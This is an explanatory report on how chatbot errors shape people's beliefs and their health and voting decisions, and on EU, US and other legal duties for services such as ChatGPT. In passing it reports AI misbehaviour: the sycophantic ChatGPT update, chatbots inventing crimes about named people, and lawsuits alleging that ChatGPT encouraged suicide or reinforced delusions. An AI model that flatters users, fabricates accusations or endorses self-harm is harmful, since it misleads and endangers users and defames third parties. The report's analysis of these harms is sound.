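Costello and colleagues then removed parts of the treatment to see which ones mattered. When the model tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, although the experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than about six points.

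These results are compatible with those of Jones and Hackenburg, because people respond to specific evidence that seems relevant, whether or not it is true. A bad answer might give the woman the false belief that her father can stop taking insulin, but if she already believed it, a good answer might well change her mind. The overall effect on public beliefs therefore depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right when its users are wrong.

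The effect also depends on whether the chatbot disagrees with the user. Researchers told the models to challenge the conspiracy theories, but an ordinary chatbot gets no such instruction and may agree with the user, as the sycophantic version of ChatGPT did in April 2025. The same team ran both the original study and the new experiments, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence.

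### Decisions about health and voting

Surveys show that many people use chatbots for decisions, but they don't measure how the decisions turn out. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults by the research center AP-NORC in late September 2026. In the poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. These figures include people who planned to use AI but may never have done so.

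*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make such decisions by giving 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

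The models did very well on their own at naming a relevant condition, but much of this knowledge never reached the participants' final answers.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

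The first drop happened partly because participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened because participants struggled to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, as 39% of the conditions in them were relevant.

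With these models and tasks, chatbot users were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, who used ordinary methods. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that its success rate was somewhat under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

Only some of these failures came from false answers. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. More often, the model was capable of a correct answer, but the participant left out details or didn't recognize the best suggestion. A filter that checked each answer for false claims would miss many of these failures.

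The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, though that might not solve the problem. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in which the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Both that test and Bean and colleagues' experiment used written cases rather than patients. People with real symptoms might take more care, or they might panic.

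Research on self-diagnosis often evaluates the chatbot's answers without tracking what happens to users. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct, and notes that the study didn't measure how often anyone got a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment as a result.

### Passing it on

The experiments on belief and decisions didn't measure whether people repeated false answers to others. The closest survey evidence comes from Warren and colleagues, who found that 52.2% of respondents said they checked AI answers to make sure they were accurate before sharing them. This suggests that sharing is common, but it doesn't show how many errors people miss and pass on.

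Users can believe a wrong answer, act on it and pass it on to people outside the conversation, as happened in the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, lawyers in the case filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the chatbot's answer was yes. The other side couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

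Court cases are a biased sample because each side has a strong reason to check the other's work. If the woman repeats a false claim about insulin in a family group chat, probably nobody will look it up, and no researcher will see it.

Errors can also return to chatbots through the web. The Georgia website that led ChatGPT to name the wrong congressional district consisted largely of AI-generated text. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested a similar process in a simulation. When one of ten search results was a fabricated page, AI agents accepted its claim 88.1% of the time. With five or more such pages, the rate was at least 98%. This suggests that a few bad pages could mislead a chatbot, but the simulation included no people, so it did not measure how many would believe or share the claim.

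Invented citations could help researchers measure how far wrong answers spread in practice. If a nonexistent court decision or scientific paper turns up in many places, researchers can trace the copies by its unusual title and sometimes find the first one. A popular myth is much harder to trace, since people could have picked it up anywhere.

### Comparing chatbots with web search

The harm from chatbots also depends on how well people would have done with web search instead. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can prominently feature severe or unlikely conditions and increase health anxiety. But in *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 63.6% to 76.2% when students used Google, although people without medical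 training might benefit less.

A chatbot can be more accurate than the web and still mislead people more often if they find its errors more convincing. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 6% of questions and users believe 80% of the wrong answers, while web pages are wrong on 10% of the same questions but people believe only 40% of the errors because they compare several pages. The chatbot would mislead people on 4.8% of questions and the web on 4%.

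A fair experiment would randomly assign people with the same questions to a chatbot or to ordinary search, and let the chatbot make its usual mistakes instead of telling it to argue for falsehoods. Researchers would record what people believed, did and told others, and ask again some weeks later. Bean and colleagues' experiment comes close for immediate medical decisions, but it didn't follow people over time or track what they shared.

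The search group would need results without AI summaries, or the experiment would partly compare one chatbot with another. Including a group that could use both search and the chatbot would also make sense. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey in which 62% of Americans who ask language models about health usually go to a search engine first, and only 14% start with a language model.

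Such an experiment would need roughly 10,000 people in each group, with one question per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.8% and 4%. Researchers could use far fewer people if they chose questions that chatbots often get wrong, but the result would then apply only to such questions.

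## What European Union law requires of ChatGPT and similar services

From January 2027, European Union law will require OpenAI to assess whether ChatGPT endangers elections, public health or its users' well-being, and to reduce the risks it finds. These duties come from the *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) impose other duties. None of the three laws contains a general ban on false answers.

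### How ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine"

Under the Digital Services Act, a company has more duties the more it does with other people's content and the more users it has. A company that only carries data, such as an internet provider, has the fewest duties. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must also let people report illegal content. Online platforms, such as social networks, are hosting services that make the stored information public. They must also handle complaints about their moderation. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

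On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the strictest tier. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, about three and a half times the threshold. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026, up 54% from 120.4 million a year earlier. These figures cover only search, as PYMNTS notes, so ChatGPT's total EU audience is larger.

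The Commission took a long time to decide. OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, and Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026.

Reports give different dates for the start of the new duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months, "i.e. by January 2027". The Commission's date fits the law. Under Article 33(6), which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, the duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company. If OpenAI was notified on August 31, the four months end on December 31.

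Some of the lighter duties already apply to ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. A chatbot can also fall under the strictest rules as part of a larger service, as Grok does through X. A stand-alone chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users has only the lighter duties.

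### Reporting an illegal answer

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. The company must confirm that it received the report, consider it carefully and tell the person what it decided, without undue delay. This duty suits a social network, where a post has a web address and disappears once the company deletes it.

Removing content works less well for a chatbot than for a website that hosts posts. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells a user that her neighbor is a convicted thief. The answer has no public address, and deleting it from her chat doesn't stop the model from writing it again for someone else. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to change the model or block answers about the neighbor. In its report for 2024, OpenAI lists actions such as closing an account, disabling a shared link, removing a custom chatbot and blocking a search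 result, none of which would correct the answer. The company describes its relevant work as dealing with content from users and third-party content in search results, which leaves out the text ChatGPT writes.

Most misleading answers fall outside Article 16 because they are legal. If ChatGPT tells the woman that her father can stop taking insulin, she can report it, but OpenAI's duty to act on illegal content probably doesn't apply.

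When the campaign group CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form with 20 reports, it got one reply, which came after seven days and didn't say which report it was about. This is poor service, but it doesn't prove a breach of Article 16, which covers illegal content. CCDH chose the answers because they were harmful, and much harmful advice is legal. One of the answers was a plan for eating about 500 calories a day. Few users could tell which dangerous answers are also illegal, so an operator that wants to hear about the dangerous ones has good reason to reply to every report.

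Article 12 of the Act requires services to give users a choice of contact methods that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI names an AI chat as its single point of contact for EU users and also gives a phone number in the American toll-free format. Whether it complies depends on how easily users can get from the chat to a person and whether the number works from Europe.

### Assessing and reducing risks

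The central new duty, in Article 34, is to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, which are risks to society that come from how the service is designed or used. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being. Falsehood is not a separate category, so a wrong polling date matters because of its effect on elections, and wrong advice about insulin because of its effect on health. An error without such effects, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, would probably fall outside the list.

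OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because models change so quickly and there is little guidance. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. It isn't clear whether each new model counts as a new function, let alone each update. OpenAI seemed to consider the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic too minor to announce beforehand, so the company might also have launched it without a legal assessment.

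OpenAI already has a suitable method for assessing toxic output in deployment simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will harass people or mishandle a mental health crisis. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for factual errors. The assessment must also take account of regional and linguistic differences. The EU has 24 official languages, and many filters miss more abuse in other languages than in English, so a good average score across languages wouldn't be enough.

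Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, but the Act leaves the choice largely to the company. For elections, OpenAI might give ChatGPT official voting information for each EU country, as it has done in the United States with data from Democracy Works. For health, it might have a second model check any claim about stopping a medicine.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check the company's compliance every year at the company's expense. An auditor could ask for figures that OpenAI's system cards leave out, such as the false positive rates of its biology and cybersecurity monitors. The Act lets a company publish its risk assessment up to three months after it receives the audit report, so the public may not see ChatGPT's first risk assessment until 2028.

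Most of these duties concern a company's procedures. If ChatGPT gives a Portuguese voter the wrong election date, the Commission can fine OpenAI only if it shows that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. A company could give a wrong date without breaking the Act if it had tested its election answers in every EU language and corrected the mistakes it found. Never testing them could break the Act even if no voter was misled.

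This approach often lets the Commission prove a breach from documents, without deciding what is true. If a company's risk reports never mention its chatbot, as Vergnolle says of X's reports and Grok, the Commission doesn't need to count bad answers to show a breach. But a company can produce thorough paperwork while its chatbot keeps misleading people. The main protection against that is Article 35's requirement that measures be "effective", but judging whether a measure works requires data on results.

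Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Actual penalties have been much smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Investigations are also slow, typically taking 18 to 24 months according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and OpenAI might release ten models in that time.

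The same article gives estimates of compliance costs for one large platform, from $150 million to €260 million a year. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of CCIA, a technology industry association. Checking a random sample of ChatGPT's answers for errors would cost far less than either estimate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 could help outsiders estimate the missing error rate. It lets researchers vetted by regulators request data to study systemic risks and whether a company's measures against them work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A medical team could ask OpenAI for a random sample of EU health conversations and have doctors judge the answers.

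OpenAI could reasonably resist handing over conversations, since people tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell their families. The Act also protects confidential information and trade secrets. As a compromise, the researchers could write the grading instructions and OpenAI could run them on its own servers, releasing only the totals and a small sample with identifying details removed. The researchers would need that sample to check the grader.

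Researchers who haven't been vetted also have a right to publicly accessible data. This is useful for studying Grok's replies on X but much less useful for studying ChatGPT, because nearly all of its answers are private.

### Does a written answer count as a search result?

Under the Act, a search engine must offer searches of "in principle, all websites", but it can return the results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

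By contrast, Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the Act's rules for hosting services did not cover what such models write. A hosting service stores information that users provide, but here the model produces the text. They also cited a 2011 judgment by the EU's highest court that a company can lose its status as a neutral host by promoting its users' content. A company whose own system writes the content is even further from neutral. They wanted lawmakers to close this gap by extending the Act's moderation rules to these models.

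Their reading of the hosting rules still seems right, but it no longer keeps ChatGPT outside the Digital Services Act. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, so ChatGPT could qualify as a search engine regardless of who writes its answers. In Recital 119 of the AI Act, lawmakers had already said that a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer could be a search engine. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) accept that the model's answers aren't hosted content, but argue that users' prompts and custom chatbots are.

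Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected to the search engine label in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, arguing that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that a tool for finding pages differs from one that delivers elaborate answers, even if those answers are based on a search. The phrase "in any format" in the legal definition is a good reply to this objection for a short summary with links, but a less convincing one for a ten-page business plan that draws on one web page. No EU court had interpreted the definition for generative AI by February 2026.

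The table shows how the Act probably treats different parts of ChatGPT.

| Part of ChatGPT | Who writes the text | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer based on a web search | OpenAI's model, using other people's pages | Search engine |
| Answer from the model's training alone | OpenAI's model | Disputed |
| Instructions and files in a public custom chatbot | A user | Hosting, and probably an online platform |
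| A user's prompts in a private chat | A user | Arguably hosting |

The second row matters most. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even without searching, because the model has absorbed much of the web and answers questions from it. They cite research suggesting that models retrieve some facts much like looking up an entry in an index. But unlike an index, which leads to pages that people wrote, a model may make up a person's birthday if it hasn't learned the date. They also cite Recital 119, but it describes a chatbot that does perform searches.

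Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. On this reading, the Act should apply when a user asks for the names of local candidates, but might not when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader reading is possible. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", which could include the chat. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. That precedent favors the narrow reading, but it isn't a close match, because people write Snapchat's private messages to one another, while the same OpenAI model can answer with and without a search, even within one conversation.

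The narrow reading could also let OpenAI reduce its legal duties by having ChatGPT search less. ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search. Under the narrow reading, the Act covers its answer to the question about insulin if it searches, but may not if it answers from its training alone, which is generally riskier. The broader reading is therefore more sensible, though it isn't settled law. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two.

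Stan also argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a safe harbour, the rule that protects companies from liability for what their users post. This probably overstates the designation's effect, because the hosting exemption covers information that a user provides and wouldn't cover the model's own words under any designation. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosting services, search engines can also use the exemption for the content it covers. Either way, the designation doesn't decide who is liable when ChatGPT defames someone.

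### Models and labels under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the models behind chatbots as well as the finished products. Since August 2, 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

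These rules mainly target rare and severe dangers. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other risks too, but ordinary mistakes about medicine or voting are far from the law's main focus.

Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the duties under the two Acts "do not map neatly" onto each other. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit duplication. If a model is part of a very large search engine, regulators should presume that managing its risks under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the matching duties in the AI Act, unless the model has significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. This makes it more important to know whether the Digital Services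 Act covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching.

The AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is a machine unless this is obvious, and they must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as Grok had done. A voluntary code from June 2026 sets out how companies can mark and label content.

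Marking an answer as AI-generated could help people who have it forwarded to them, but it doesn't make the answer true, and the person who asked ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote it. Rewording the text can also remove the mark, and copying the text loses any hidden data in the file. People who publish AI-written text about matters of public interest must normally disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A partisan site posing as a local newspaper could meet that condition by having an editor review the text and take responsibility for it.

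### False statements about real people

The GDPR comes closest to requiring true answers, but only about people. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only filter answers about the person, which would also block accurate information.

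The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for such questions and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. If it is, ChatGPT could repeat the story when a web search fails.

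A task force of European privacy regulators concluded in 2024 that warning users about possible mistakes isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. It didn't say how accurate a chatbot has to be. Taken literally, the rule might require that a model never invent anything about anyone, which no current model can guarantee. "Every reasonable step" is a more workable standard, and it should become stricter as developers learn to make models decline questions about people they know little about.

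In December 2024, the Italian privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million, the best-known GDPR penalty against the company. The fine was mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to inform people, failing to report a data breach and lacking age checks, and had little to do with false answers. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

### A legal duty to tell the truth?

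In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found only limited duties of truth in EU law, mostly for particular sectors. They argue that this leaves a gap in the law on careless speech, their term for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do too little harm for anyone to sue, but the damage to science, education and public knowledge can build up. They propose a general duty of truth for the companies that provide language models.

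One precedent they cite is a 2013 German case about Google's autocomplete, which had paired a businessman's name with the words for "Scientology" and "fraud". Germany's highest civil court treated the suggestions as Google's own content but held Google responsible only once it knew about the violation. The case therefore supports a duty to correct known errors more than it supports a duty to prevent them.

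The gap may soon narrow for serious injuries. New EU product liability rules cover software and apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. It is unclear whether false advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. If the woman's father died after following ChatGPT's advice, a court could compare the advice to that column or treat ChatGPT as faulty software.

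The main objection to a general duty of truth is that someone has to decide what is true. A government could use such a duty to punish answers that contradict its account of a war or a corruption scandal. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) that the right to free expression doesn't prohibit people from passing on information that they strongly suspect may be untrue. A chatbot has no such right, but its users have a right to receive information. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide how developers align models with the truth. Public consultation might help in choosing sources or deciding how to present a scientific dispute, but a majority can be wrong, and consultation can't establish what happened yesterday.

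A duty that penalized every false answer would be open to this objection and would probably also backfire, because the easiest way to avoid wrong answers is to answer less often. A company facing such penalties would have good reason to prefer a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which is rarely wrong but often declines to answer, even if its users learned less.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to take reasonable care. A law could require operators to measure how often their chatbots are wrong about settled matters such as drug doses and voting deadlines, publish the results, and correct errors that people report. A regulator would check the operators' methods and would seldom have to rule on a disputed fact. The Digital Services Act already partly requires this for elections and health, since OpenAI could hardly show that its measures work without measuring errors. But the Act doesn't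 specifically require OpenAI to publish an error rate, and it does little about mistakes in subjects such as history, where harm to society is harder to show.

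## Duties and liability in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Digital Services Act, and the main remedy for harm caused by a chatbot is a lawsuit by the injured person or a state government. The United Kingdom relies on a regulator, Ofcom, which makes online services assess and reduce certain risks in advance. China tells companies directly what their systems must not write.

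If a man died after ChatGPT told him he could stop taking insulin, his family could sue OpenAI in the United States, but they would have to prove that the advice caused his death and, for most claims, that OpenAI was careless or its product was defective. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom could probably do nothing about the answer itself, because wrong medical advice is usually lawful. A Chinese company would already have had a duty to take steps to make its answers more accurate, but that wouldn't guarantee the family compensation.

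### Section 230 and text the chatbot writes

OpenAI could invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as a defense in an American court. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. According to Reason, if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible, not Meta.

Many courts hold that a company loses this protection if it materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes cases with both outcomes. Google kept its protection when a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in an indecency case, because Google had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text. The website Accusearch lost its protection because it had paid researchers to obtain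 the confidential phone records it sold.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. It writes only when a user prompts it, and it predicts words from patterns in other people's writing. Search engines' autocomplete works similarly, and two federal trial courts have protected its suggestions. But ChatGPT also composes whole passages that nobody has written before. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks the law doesn't protect a company from claims over such text, according to Reason.

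Cox's view is most convincing for hallucinations. If ChatGPT invents an embezzlement charge, no one else provided that information. If it quotes a web page accurately, OpenAI's position is much closer to Google's. A summary falls in between. OpenAI might therefore have more protection when ChatGPT copies a blogger's bad advice about insulin word for word than when it makes up the same advice.

The question was still open in August 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A federal court in California has ruled that a website doesn't lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate users' posts. In two cases about Meta's advertising tools, the same court found that using AI to improve or rewrite content might fall outside the law's protection.

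Chatbot companies have had little reason to force a ruling on Section 230. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had not raised Section 230 in its best-known case by October 2025, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this suggested companies doubted the defense would work. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, offers another explanation: a company that can win on other grounds would be foolish to risk a bad precedent. Losing the protection also wouldn't make a company liable, since the plaintiff would still have to prove the underlying claim.

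### Defamation

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. It falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. Eric Goldman's blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out the court's reasons:

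1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.
2. Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against hallucination industry-leading.
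3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. He also couldn't get punitive damages, because he hadn't asked for a retraction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the chatbot would hallucinate. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been.

The ruling is less informative about readers who believe what they read. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the answer. But many students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues switched to wrong answers despite a similar warning. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI partly sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

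A case against Google has gone further. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, an activist, complains of 22 statements by Google's AI between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg. He says they are all false, and Google doesn't contend that they are true.

Starbuck's case differs from Walters's mainly because Starbuck says he warned the company first. He complained publicly about Google's chatbot Bard in December 2023, exchanged emails with a Google employee, and sent notices that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. As a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams held that ignored notices could help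 prove this.

Google argued that its warnings about accuracy would stop a reasonable person from believing the statements. The judge postponed ruling on this argument because the court had no evidence of which warnings people saw. Delaware law also doesn't require Starbuck to show that a reader believed the statements.

At this stage, the court had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether he could possibly win, so Judge Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a message saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted that the number could be right, but the message is poor evidence because a chatbot that generates false criminal convictions can also generate a false user count. Google's own records would be a much better source.

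### Deaths and injuries

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI after he formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. Her lawyers described the chatbot as a defective product. This description matters because American law strongly protects speech but places well-established duties on manufacturers to make their products safe.

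In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case continue. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the court held that the companies plausibly owed users a duty of care, given the foreseeable risks of humanlike chatbots. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never went to trial.

The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, and are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody intervened. The parents also allege that OpenAI had technology to shut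 down conversations and used it to protect copyrighted material but not people at risk of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a court filing in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and say something dangerous in the next.

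In February 2026 the San Francisco court brought together 12 cases, including *Raine*, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. More families have sued since, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that the dispute was still going on in December.

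These cases all concern conversations that allegedly made a vulnerable person worse, but a plain factual error raises a different problem. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court considered the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook to choose which mushrooms to eat. It ruled that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

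OpenAI would compare ChatGPT to the mushroom guide, and an injured user would compare it to the chart. The user could also argue that Putnam did not write the guide, whereas OpenAI's own system writes ChatGPT's answers.

A family could also argue that OpenAI was negligent. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that it is careless to skip a precaution when:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Checking six claims in an answer costs about 3 cents at OpenAI's list prices. Suppose one in a million answers about stopping a medicine leads to a death, which a court values at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 per answer, so a 3-cent check that prevented 40% of those deaths would save $4 per answer. If only one answer in a billion led to a death, the check would save 0.4 cents per answer, and skipping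 it would be reasonable.

Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody has reliable numbers for ChatGPT. Still, the formula shows why a court might expect careful checks on medical advice but not on every answer.

### Consumer protection suits by the states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also dispute OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", citing dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions. They allege that OpenAI ignored whistleblowers and released models without enough safety testing.

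Florida had filed the first such suit on June 1, naming OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from calling the chatbot safe. The state's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

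These suits avoid some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death, because a state can generally win a deception claim by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers about something important. The case then depends largely on how much OpenAI's public statements differed from what it knew.

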